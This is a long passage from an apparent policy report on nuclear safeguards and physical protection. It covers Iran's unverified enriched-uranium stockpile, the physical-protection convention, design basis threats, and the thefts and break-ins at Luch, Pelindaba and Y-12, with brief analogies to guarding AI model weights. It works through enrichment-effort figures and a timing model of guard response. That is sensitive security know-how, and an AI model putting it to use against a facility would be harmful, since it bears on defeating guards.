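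Environmental sampling works because tiny particles of uranium leak from the pipes of enrichment plants and settle on walls, floors and clothing, and cleaning rarely removes all of them. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the mix of isotopes in single particles. A particle with 20 percent uranium-235, far above the natural level, is evidence that someone enriched uranium at the site or brought it there already enriched. In Iraq in 1991, inspectors found particles consistent with enrichment by electromagnetic separation. Sampling does not show how much uranium there was, and particles may have arrived on second-hand equipment.

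If the protocol had applied to Iraq in 1989, it would probably have exposed the work at Tuwaitha, because inspectors could have entered the neighbouring buildings and wiped the benches for traces of nuclear material. Tarmiya would have been harder to find. It was not on a declared site, so the IAEA would first have needed a reason to look there, such as satellite images, purchasing records or a defector's account. A government that hides a plant will also leave it out of the longer declaration the protocol requires, but it then has to tell more lies and keep them consistent with one another and with what inspectors find.

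The protocol is also voluntary. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006 and again for some years until February 2021, when it also stopped applying the modified Code 3.1. Since then inspectors have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests its centrifuges.

### Iran from June 2025 to November 2026

Iran's uranium was mostly in declared plants that inspectors visited regularly, but an older dispute concerned other locations. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at several of them. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit, which the IAEA cancelled because the bombing began the next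 morning. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which Grossi sent to the Board on 4 June 2026, is the main source for the events that followed.

- 13–24 June 2025: Israel attacks several Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States strikes three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stops inspecting and decides by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.
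- 2 July 2025: Iran's president signs a law that suspends cooperation with the IAEA.
- 9 September 2025: Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agree in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites.
- 28 September 2025: Earlier UN sanctions on Iran return at the request of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* recounts.
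- 20 November 2025: The Board asks for quarterly reports on the uranium stockpile, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel attack again, two days after Grossi attended US–Iranian talks in Geneva. The IAEA stops inspecting for a second time.
- June 2026: The Board demands full information and access by 21 votes to 3. The United States and Iran sign a preliminary deal to end the war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).
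- 9 September 2026: The Board votes 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Fighting has flared up again by then.
- 13 November 2026: The IAEA circulates its latest report. Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while it is under threat of attack.

Inspectors regained some access between the two rounds of fighting. They returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August 2025. By 27 February 2026, Iran had let them into 12 of the 13 facilities that the June strikes did not hit, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was an unfinished power plant that held no nuclear material.

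Since the war resumed on 28 February, IAEA inspectors have inspected only Bushehr, most recently on 12–15 September. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025, but the IAEA's February report shows that inspectors had visited others before the war resumed. Bushehr is the least worrying site because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

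Iran has let no inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any uranium. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant in November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### 440.9 kilograms

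The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025. On that day Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the IAEA worked out the other 8 kg from the plants' past operating records. If all of it was at 60 percent, the stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg
264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

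Iran would probably enrich its 60 percent uranium further before using it in a weapon, but little of that work remains. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, making 1.75 kg of 60 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 219 units if the plant's waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Turning that 1.75 kg into 1 kg of 90 percent uranium takes just over 2 more units if the waste from this step contains 20 percent. Iran has therefore already done about 99 percent of the work. The remaining 1 percent still requires working centrifuges, and the IAEA can no longer say how many Iran has.

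The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. At the end of July 2025, it told Iran that a check of the country's stock was already overdue. By mid-November 2026, the stock had gone 17 months without a check.

During that time the IAEA has lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of seals, camera footage and counts that lets them rely on an old measurement. To restore it, inspectors would have to find the containers, measure the uranium again and explain every difference from the June 2025 figures. Installing new cameras would not be enough. The work will be difficult after a bombing, because some of the uranium may be under rubble and some may have leaked or burned.

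Inspectors also have little room for error. One significant quantity is slightly under a tenth of the stock, so if they could account for only 90 percent of the uranium-235, the rest would be enough for a bomb. The longer the gap lasts, the more they will have to rely on records kept by Iran, the party under suspicion.

There is little outside evidence about the state of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA and Western powers believe that most of it is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in early 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic around the entrance in commercial satellite pictures. The pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying, so the IAEA asked to inspect the complex. Iran replied that the complex had come under illegal attack and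 did not let inspectors in.

### Iran's reasons and the IAEA's reply

Iran mainly argues that nobody can apply peacetime rules to sites under bombardment. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its essential security. It added that an end to the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. By November it was citing the US president's public threats to attack its nuclear sites again. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

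Iran also objects that the information might reach its enemies. In November it complained to the IAEA about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and insisted that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential.

The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Grossi wrote in February that cooperation could not depend on the removal of "perceived threats". He has also condemned attacks on nuclear facilities, whatever the context. The IAEA has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account and to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. In November it suggested that inspectors could return gradually. The United States, Britain, France and Germany go further and say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses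 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters).

Iran's security argument is stronger than its critics usually allow. Declaring the location of 440.9 kg of near-weapon-grade uranium would also give an attacker a target. Iran had declared the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed. The IAEA's reports go to its member states, including the United States, and news agencies saw the confidential November report on the day it went out. If declaring a site makes an attack on it more likely, other governments may become less willing to declare theirs, and safeguards depend on those declarations.

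But the argument does not cover everything that Iran has withheld. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1 more than four years before the strikes, and the Board's finding of June 2025 concerned failures going back to 2019. The IAEA has also asked for a written report on the affected sites, which Iran could prepare without admitting inspectors. Iran had agreed in Cairo to provide one, when the IAEA was willing to negotiate how to check it. A state that feared only for its security could have tried to negotiate who would see the report and how much it would reveal about locations. In February, Grossi wrote that Iran had not responded to the offer to discuss such arrangements.

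### Detected, suspected or no longer verifiable

Public discussion of Iran often conflates several claims that need different evidence. The IAEA has not reported detecting the diversion of any of the 440.9 kg of uranium. To do so, by Carlson's standard, it would need evidence that Iran had probably put the uranium to a prohibited use. An empty storage tunnel would not be enough, because Iran might have moved the uranium to protect it from bombs.

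Suspicion is easier to support. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have enriched uranium to 60 percent. It has refused inspectors access for 17 months, which the IAEA calls a matter of "proliferation concern", and the IAEA and Western governments maintain that it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. However, Iran denies wanting a weapon, and a state with nothing to hide might also refuse to reveal its enriched uranium while two countries were bombing its nuclear sites.

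The Board's formal finding is weaker than either of these claims and much easier to establish. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board repeated that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It had used nearly the same words on 12 June 2025, when the inspectors still knew where the 440.9 kg was. The doubt then came from the undeclared locations. After the strikes it also extended to the declared stock, so similar wording now covers a far larger gap in what the IAEA knows.

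For Iraq in early 1991, the answers would have been different. Iraq had not completed any diversion of its declared fuel, so there was none to detect. Few people outside Iraq suspected the scale of its secret plants, and the IAEA had been reporting that the declared material was accounted for. Those reports were true, but they reassured people about a country that was building two enrichment plants and had a plan to use the declared fuel.

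### Detection without enforcement

Inspectors can detect some violations and report them, and the risk of detection makes cheating harder. Iraq's programme gives a rough idea of how much harder. The fuel at Tuwaitha held more than 20 kg of uranium-235, but while inspectors were counting it, Iraq could not use it without being found out within months. Iraq instead spent most of a decade building a separate enrichment industry, which produced less than 100 grams of uranium-235. When it did decide to use the fuel, it was already facing a war and had less to lose from discovery.

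The IAEA relies on its Board, whose members are governments, to report findings of non-compliance to the Security Council. The agency's Statute requires these reports, but the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that the Board repeatedly put off reporting Iran to give it time to change course. The report went out 15 months after the finding. The delay left time for several rounds of talks, but the IAEA learned nothing about the uranium during those months.

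The Security Council can order a state to comply and impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto either measure. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China voted against the September referral, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access when he addressed the Council in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He still did not have access when the Board met in November.

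The Board's previous referral of Iran, in 2006, led to sanctions. They helped bring about a 2015 deal that limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60 percent in 2021. An IAEA report can start this kind of pressure, but other governments decide whether to maintain it.

The IAEA has few penalties of its own. It can suspend a state's technical assistance and membership privileges, and it can ask for the return of material it supplied. It cannot seize uranium or force its way into a site. It removed Iraq's highly enriched fuel under Resolution 687, which the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat. The fresh fuel went to Russia in November 1991, and the last of the used fuel followed in February 1994. An ordinary safeguards agreement gives the agency no right to remove material in this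 way. An outside inspectorate for AI companies would have the same weakness unless governments gave it a means of enforcement.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which safeguards could never have done. The strikes also ended the inspections that had accounted for nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. Supporters of the strikes can fairly answer that knowing the size of a stockpile does not prevent its use and that Iran cannot enrich it further without centrifuges. But nobody outside Iran can now check how many centrifuges it has left, or whether some of them are at the enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. The strikes reduced what Iran could do with the uranium, but the IAEA cannot find out by how much.

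### Why guards and fences do not help

Physical protection assumes that the state is not the threat. At Tuwaitha, the guards worked for the government that planned to dissolve the fuel, and better guards would have made the plan harder to discover by keeping out anyone who might have reported it. The soldiers who fired over the inspectors' heads near Fallujah were doing a guard force's normal job of keeping outsiders away from equipment their government wanted to protect.

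The same is true of buildings. A deep tunnel with one entrance protects uranium well from thieves and to some extent from bombs, but it is also a good place to hide uranium from inspectors. Loyal staff don't help inspectors either, and several of the main revelations about Iraq came from defectors.

Foreign guards answering to an international body would only partly solve this problem. They would make a diversion visible, because the state would have to overpower or expel them. But the state would have to admit them first, and could surround them with its own army at any time. Iran has shown that it can keep unarmed inspectors out by sending a letter, and any government would find a few dozen armed foreigners harder to accept.

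Guards still matter at Isfahan because the uranium there could also tempt a thief or a disloyal officer. No outsider has checked the stock for 17 months, and Iran is at war and lost its supreme leader and other senior officials in the February attacks. About 42 kg of the 60 percent uranium contains one significant quantity. If someone took that much from the tunnels, the IAEA would currently have no way of knowing, and only Iran's own guards could prevent the theft.

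## The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material

Iran's guards at Isfahan answer only to Iran's government. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 138 parties to the current version of the main treaty on guarding nuclear material, and Iran is not among them. If Iran joined, it would take on new duties, but outsiders would learn little more about how it guards its uranium, because the Convention leaves each government to check its own guards.

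The original 1980 treaty has 165 parties, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*. For 27 of them, the original text is still the only one in force.

### What the 1980 text required

When governments negotiated the Convention in the late 1970s, they considered physical protection a domestic matter, as NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation) explains. They accepted binding standards only for civil material in international transport. Under the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a party may not export nuclear material until it has assurances that the shipment will be protected to a set level during transport. The same condition applies to imports from countries outside the Convention, and to shipments that cross a party's territory between two countries outside the Convention.

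The Convention also requires each party to make it a crime to steal nuclear material, embezzle it, obtain it by fraud or extort it with threats. If a suspect is in a party's territory, the government must either extradite that person or hand the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever and without undue delay". Two countries with no extradition treaty can use the Convention in place of one. These rules are meant to keep thieves from finding a safe place to hide in any member country.

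When material goes missing, the government concerned must alert, as soon as possible, other countries that appear to be affected. If a state asks for help recovering the material, parties must provide it "to the maximum feasible extent".

The 1980 text's articles on crime and recovery covered civil nuclear material in domestic use and storage from the start. NTI's summary, which says the text does not apply to civil material outside international transport, is therefore too narrow. Stealing nuclear material from a plant in a member country in 1990 was a crime under the Convention, although the Convention set no standard for the plant's physical protection.

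### Three categories of material

An annex sorts material into categories by how useful it would be to a bomb maker, and the more useful categories require stronger protection. The main thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor are as follows.

| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Protection in storage during international transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, but only people who have passed a trustworthiness check may enter, and the guards stay in close contact with response forces |
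| II | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, a physical barrier and a few controlled entrances |
| III | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

Fresh fuel for ordinary power reactors contains less than 10 percent uranium-235, so it is never classified above Category III. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains more than 50 times the Category I threshold of uranium-235.

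Category I begins at a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth of its significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. The low thresholds make sense against thieves, who may steal more than once or buy material from one another.

The Convention allows weaker protection for some used fuel because its radiation makes it dangerous to handle. A state may lower this fuel by one category while it gives off more than 1 gray per hour at a distance of one metre. At that rate, a person would take several hours to absorb a usually fatal dose, so the rule assumes that thieves care about their own health. That assumption was easier to make in 1980 than after the suicide attacks of September 2001.

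### What the 2005 amendment added

Besides covering civil material at home, the amendment requires each party to protect nuclear facilities against sabotage, which it defines as a deliberate act against a facility or material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. It adds sabotage and smuggling to the list of crimes, along with organising or directing any other crime on the list. Governments can no longer refuse extradition on the ground that the offence was political. They must also pass on credible warnings of sabotage in another country, though each decides how.

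The amendment's twelve fundamental principles set out what a national protection system should contain. The regulator should be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. Protection should be based on the state's current evaluation of the threat and be strictest where theft or sabotage would do the most harm. An attacker should have to get through several layers of different kinds, so that a failure in one does not expose the whole site. Operators should write emergency plans and rehearse them. Organisations should also give priority to security culture, the habits of staff and managers on which all these measures depend.

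These principles contain no numbers. The protection levels in the table still bind states only for international transport, so the Convention does not specify how many barriers or guards are enough for material that never leaves its vault. A state may also exempt material that it "reasonably decides" does not need the full regime, and should then protect it by "prudent management practice".

### Nobody to check

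Each state should inspect its own plants, but the Convention gives no outside body the right to inspect them. The IAEA arranges visits by foreign experts through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service, but only at a government's request, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection*. NTI records a two-week mission to Rwanda in 2024 and one to France in 2011, with a follow-up in 2018. A government that suspects its plants would do badly can avoid embarrassment by not requesting a visit.

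Reporting under the Convention is also limited. Parties must tell the IAEA which laws and regulations put the Convention into effect. Oman joined the amended Convention in June 2022 but had not submitted its legislation by February 2025, according to NTI. Even if every party complied, the result would be a collection of laws and regulations that would not show whether a site's alarms work. A government also need not report on a prosecution if the theft, the thief and the material all stayed within its country.

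Parties can take disputes to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but at least 17 have opted out, among them China, France, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The Convention also excludes military material, including most of the world's highly enriched uranium. The amendment's preamble gives an assurance that such material has and will continue to have "stringent physical protection", but no state has to demonstrate this to the others.

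Governments defend these gaps on grounds of sovereignty and secrecy. Guarding a plant involves armed force, police intelligence and background checks on citizens, which few states would put under foreign supervision. Knowing guard numbers and response times would also help an attacker. The Convention therefore does not require parties to supply information that would jeopardise their security.

Critics reply that a bomb made from plutonium stolen in one country may go off in another. They can also point to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which many of the same governments submit regular reports on their reactors for other countries to question. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because disclosure can help a thief but does not make hazards such as earthquakes worse. The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold the layout of an alarm system, but a poor reason to withhold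 whether the regulator is independent or whether guards held an exercise last year. Confidential peer review would address most of the concern about secrecy, and the voluntary missions show that governments can admit foreign experts without publishing everything the experts see.

### The conferences of 2022 and 2027

The parties to the amended Convention first met to review it in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, a year late because of the pandemic and about a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They still agreed on an outcome document by consensus, so cooperation against theft continued despite the war. That August, the dispute over the war prevented the NPT's review conference from reaching consensus.

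Agreement was easier because no country was under examination. In *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection*, Case Lackner (2024) writes that most of the formal preparations went into rules of procedure and the programme. She says the conference was meant to judge whether the Convention was adequate, not to review how parties were carrying it out. The treaty's wording is broader, since it calls for a conference to review "the implementation of this Convention and its adequacy". Her account describes how governments have chosen to read that wording. The public cannot assess implementation from the national statements made in 2022, because they are not publicly available, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a project of Hiroshima Prefecture.

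The outcome document was also vague about new threats. It mentioned technological developments "in general" but, as Case Lackner points out, did not single out AI or uncrewed vehicles. She would like experts to discuss such topics during the preparations, and non-governmental organisations to start the conversations that governments find too sensitive.

A majority of parties asked for a second conference, and the IAEA plans to hold it on 5–9 April 2027. In *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase, 2025), NTI's director for nuclear policy proposed reusing the 2022 rules to leave more time for substance. Her timetable had expert meetings in late 2025 and spring 2026, followed by a preparatory committee in the last quarter of 2026 to settle the programme and start negotiating the outcome document. She warned that without early direction from the parties, the IAEA would probably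 hold only one committee meeting in 2026, mostly about procedure. In March 2026, the European Union was still looking forward to the preparations (*EU Statement on Agenda item 3*, 2026), which left little time for expert meetings before the committee.

Consensus may be harder to reach this time. Neakrase notes that the IAEA's 2024 nuclear security conference failed to agree on a ministerial declaration, and she advises the parties to plan for failure in 2027 as well. Above all, she wants them to request a third conference so that reviews become regular. She does not want a formal assessment of how states perform, and Case Lackner likewise says that organisers of regional discussions would have to stress that no individual state was under review. Compulsory peer review is a distant prospect if even the Convention's supporters ask for so little.

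The European Union also told the IAEA's Board in the same statement that parts of the agency's nuclear security work had a significant funding shortfall. This work depends partly on voluntary contributions, so a government that wants help may have to wait until another government pays for it.

### From principles to a guarded building

The practical detail comes from IAEA recommendations called INFCIRC/225. The agency published the current version, Revision 5, in 2011, and Hiroshima for Peace notes that each state decides how to implement it. A new revision was in preparation in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute.

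Revision 5 recommends a type of area for each category of material. Category III material should be kept in an area with limited access. Category II material should be kept in a protected area, surrounded by a barrier and alarms. Category I material should be kept in an inner area inside the protected one, with tighter control over who enters and what they carry out. Revision 5 also recommends regular testing, including mock attacks to test the guards of the most sensitive material.

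None of this binds a state directly. It becomes binding when a regulator writes it into an operator's licence or a supplier country makes it a condition of selling fuel or reactors. Practice can lag at each stage. NTI (2025) judged that the nuclear industry still had "far to go" in making security principles part of corporate practice, and cited renewed interest in reprocessing and in reactors that would run on weapons-usable fuel.

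For the most dangerous material, the recommendations call for a design basis threat, the state's written description of the attackers that the protection system must be able to defeat. Operators need this description to decide how strong barriers such as walls should be. Intelligence services, police and the regulator develop it from what real criminals and terrorists have done and might do. It specifies how many attackers there are, what weapons, tools, vehicles and technical knowledge they have, whether an insider is helping them, and whether they are willing to die.

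An invented example might describe six armed outsiders with power tools, a lorry and floor plans from a dismissed employee. The operator designs the system to stop those six, and the regulator tests it against them. If twelve attackers come instead, the operator may lose the plutonium despite having met every legal duty.

The choice of six is partly political. Planning for each additional attacker requires more guards and thicker walls, so operators have a financial reason to argue for a weaker threat. Because the document is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the operators succeeded.

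### Detect, delay, respond

A protection system has to detect an attack, delay the attackers and bring an armed response before they finish, because locks can't hold a determined thief indefinitely and cameras can't stop one at all. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, developed the standard way to calculate whether such a system will succeed. The guards interrupt an attack only if, when the alarm sounds, the attackers still need more time to finish than the guards need to arrive.

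Suppose thieves want to steal a container from a storage site. After climbing the fence, they need 2 minutes to cross the yard, 3 to break through the outer door, 5 to break through the vault door, 1 to pick up the container and 2 to leave the site. The guards need 9 minutes to confirm an alarm, travel to the site and take up positions. Each alarm, if it works, sounds as soon as the thieves reach it.

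| Alarm | Chance that it detects the thieves | Time the thieves still need | Do the guards arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 13 minutes | Yes |
| Outer door | 0.8 | 11 minutes | Yes |
| Vault door | 0.9 | 8 minutes | No |
| Inside the vault | 0.99 | 3 minutes | No |

Only the fence and the outer door count. The best sensor in the building is inside the vault, where it will almost certainly tell the guards about a theft they are too late to stop. The thieves avoid interruption if both of the outer alarms miss them:

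Probability of interruption = 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9

The guards must then win. Suppose that they defeat this group of attackers in 80 percent of the cases in which they arrive in time, which engineers call the probability of neutralisation. Then:

Effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The thieves would succeed in 28 percent of attempts. The figure does not say how often anyone will try.

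The calculation shows where money would help. Two more minutes of delay at the vault door would give the guards time to respond to that alarm too, raising the probability of interruption to 0.99 and effectiveness to about 0.79. The same delay before the fence sensor would achieve nothing, because the thieves would not yet have been detected. Better training that raised the probability of neutralisation to 0.95 would help more than the delay at the vault door, bringing effectiveness to about 0.86.

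Saboteurs are harder to stop than thieves in this store because they only need to reach the material, not carry it out. This takes 3 minutes off the time in every row, so only the fence alarm sounds early enough. The probability of interruption therefore drops to 0.5 and effectiveness to 0.4.

Real analyses are more complicated. The time needed to break through a door varies, and a storm may disable two sensors at once, although the formula assumes they fail independently. Attackers will also look for the weakest route, so analysts have to repeat the calculation for every way in. An insider who switches off both outer alarms reduces the probability of interruption to zero, however well the guards can fight.

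The arithmetic also explains the secrecy, because a thief who knew that the guards need 9 minutes to arrive could plan to stay undetected until less than 9 minutes of work remained.

### Attackers beyond the description

A design basis threat does not count the government that writes it among the possible attackers. That government licenses the operator, and its police and army help the guards during an attack, so a guard force built to defeat them would have to be ready to fight its own reinforcements. The Convention similarly makes it a crime to possess or use nuclear material in a harmful way only "without lawful authority", and its article on sabotage exempts acts that conform to the law of the country where the plant stands. A minister who lawfully orders plutonium into a weapons programme therefore commits no crime under the Convention, although an employee who embezzles the same plutonium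 does.

The description excludes foreign armies for the more practical reason that no company can afford to defeat one. The US rule dates from 1967, after an objector to a planned reactor at Turkey Point in Florida asked for protection against an attack from Cuba. The regulator decided that reactor owners need not design their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States. A federal court upheld the decision the following year, leaving national defence to the national government.

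In general, the operator is responsible for attackers up to the design basis threat, and the state for anything stronger. The state may send soldiers, shoot down an aircraft or arrest the plotters before they set out. The operator still has to raise the alarm and hold out until help comes. This works only if the operator and the state have rehearsed together.

Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022 with a force far too strong for any plant's guards to defeat, and the Ukrainian state could not stop them either. The Convention does not govern what armed forces do in an armed conflict, but it states that this exclusion does not authorise attacks on peaceful nuclear plants. At the Vienna conference later that month, the American diplomat Bonnie Jenkins called Russia's conduct "brazen and irresponsible", according to NTI. Four years later, the European Union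 was still asking the IAEA for a paper on nuclear security in armed conflict.

Foreign intelligence services are hard to classify as either a threat that operators must guard against or one left to the state. They have a government's budget, but they may work through a bribed technician or malicious software, and an operator can plan for both without knowing who is behind them. A design basis threat can therefore include these methods even if it excludes military attack. Governments have to choose how much of a foreign state's effort a private custodian should have to withstand, and a company that holds valuable model weights needs its government to make that choice too.

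## Thefts and break-ins at Luch, Pelindaba and Y-12

A design basis threat does not cover a guard who silences an alarm without looking outside, or a trusted engineer whose bag nobody searches. Lapses like these helped an engineer steal uranium from Russia's Luch institute in 1992, armed men break into South Africa's Pelindaba research centre in 2007, and three protesters reach the uranium store at Y-12, an American weapons plant, in 2012.

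### An engineer at Luch

Luch, in the town of Podolsk south of Moscow, did research on reactors that used highly enriched uranium. Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked there for more than 25 years. He weighed the uranium, kept the accounts for it and handed it out to research teams. Between May and September 1992 he took some of it home in 25 to 30 small amounts, according to *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, a case study by Camp, an analyst at Sandia.

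In a 1996 Frontline interview (*Yuri Smirnov*, which gets his first name wrong), Smirnov recalled that investigators counted 1,538 grams. Potter and Sokova (2002), in a survey of nuclear smuggling, also give about 1.5 kg, enriched to 90 percent. The stolen uranium therefore contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, which is one eighteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity but enough to fall into the Convention's Category II.

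Luch had almost no protection against its own staff. Smirnov could work alone with the uranium, nobody searched bags, and the exits had no radiation detectors. His theft did not show up in the accounts either, because Luch accepted processing losses of up to 3 percent of its material. Camp puts the theft at about 1 percent of the facility's material. On those figures, Luch had roughly 150 kg and could have lost about 4.6 kg before it had to explain the loss.

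The police found the uranium by accident, and Luch had not noticed that any was missing. By Smirnov's account, he was at a railway station, on his way to look for a buyer in Moscow, when officers stopped him along with neighbours who had stolen batteries from a factory. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police arrested him in October 1992 because they suspected him of stealing equipment from Luch. Smirnov had hoped to earn at most $500, about two years' salary, to replace his refrigerator and gas stove after inflation wiped out the value of his pay. A court gave him three years' probation.

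Many sites in the former Soviet Union had similar weaknesses, and the United States paid for better accounting, fences and alarms. By October 2009 the work was complete at 210 storage sites, according to the US-Korea Institute's *Nuclear Security 2012*, but it had taken nearly twice the ten years planners expected. Afterward, some Russian sites could not afford spare parts, or even electricity for the alarms.

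The NPT did not oblige Russia, a recognised nuclear-weapon state, to accept IAEA safeguards at Luch. Inspectors might have questioned the 3 percent allowance, because Camp notes that the IAEA recommends basing loss limits on the amount of material needed for a weapon. But they would probably not have caught Smirnov, because even the 4.6 kg that Luch could have lost without question contained only about a sixth of a significant quantity.

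### Armed men at Pelindaba

South Africa built six nuclear bombs under apartheid and later dismantled them. It keeps about 220 kg of highly enriched uranium from the bombs in a basement vault at Pelindaba, west of Pretoria. In 2007 the site had an electrified fence, alarms, cameras, guards and an emergency control centre.

Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men cut through the fence at Pelindaba, disabled some of the alarms and broke into the control centre. A second group got through the fence elsewhere at about the same time. The men in the control centre shot an off-duty firefighter in the chest, but his fiancée had already called for help, and both groups fled. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba*, an investigation by American journalists, she was covering a colleague's shift and he was keeping her company. The site's security forces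 never confronted the intruders.

Nobody has established what the raiders wanted. South African ministers called the raid a routine burglary. The head of the state corporation that runs Pelindaba hired a private investigator, who concluded in an unpublished report that the raiders had special training and inside help and were probably after the uranium. The journalists learned this from people who knew the report. According to a leaked South African intelligence briefing from 2009, reported in Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* (2015), the country's spies suspected China of seeking technology for a new type of reactor that Pelindaba was helping to develop.

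Matthew Bunn, a former White House adviser, argued that "nobody breaks through a 10,000-volt security fence to steal someone's cellphone". This is a good argument against a random burglary, but it fits industrial espionage just as well as uranium theft. The evidence for espionage is also thin, because the briefing reports only a suspicion, supported by China's later progress on the reactor. Accounts of what was stolen differ too. The Center for Public Integrity mentions only a phone, while the operator's account in World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* includes a computer. Even if China sent the raiders, they were thieves from South Africa's point of view, so guards were the right defence.

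Neither the fence and alarms nor the people watching the cameras brought a response in time. The operator suspended a manager and dismissed two guards who should have been monitoring the screens. More than seven years later, prosecutors had charged nobody. The raiders did not reach the vault, so the raid did not test the vault's own defences.

South Africa's uranium is under IAEA safeguards because the country is a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. South Africa's representative at the IAEA later cited these safeguards in answer to American worries about Pelindaba. He recalled asking the Americans, "Don't you trust the IAEA?", and he pointed out that the agency inspected the vault and reported on it. But the inspectors were checking that South Africa had not diverted the uranium, and their seals and cameras could not have stopped armed men. After a raid, inspectors could help establish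 whether any uranium was missing.

South Africa at first declined American help and invited IAEA security experts instead. In January 2008 the experts reported "no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat" and recommended training and equipment. The South African government had to clear their statement before its release, according to a longer article by the Center for Public Integrity. South Africa later accepted further upgrades after the United States offered $8 million and threatened to withhold fuel for a research reactor. Years after the raid, a reporter who visited Pelindaba twice found the new fingerprint scanners out of order, and a guard waved him through both times.

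### Three protesters at Y-12

Y-12, in Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American weapons and naval reactors. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists cut through three fences, defaced the outer wall of the uranium store and beat it with a hammer. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Michael Walli and Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun.

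The Department of Energy's internal watchdog investigated within days. Its report, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), describes a site where several alarms sounded and hardly anyone acted on them:

- Nobody promptly sent an officer to see what had set off the alarms.
- A guard searched the area with a camera, and the protesters appeared in the picture, but he did not notice them.
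- Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards who heard the hammering assumed that it was maintenance work.
- The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call and noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender.

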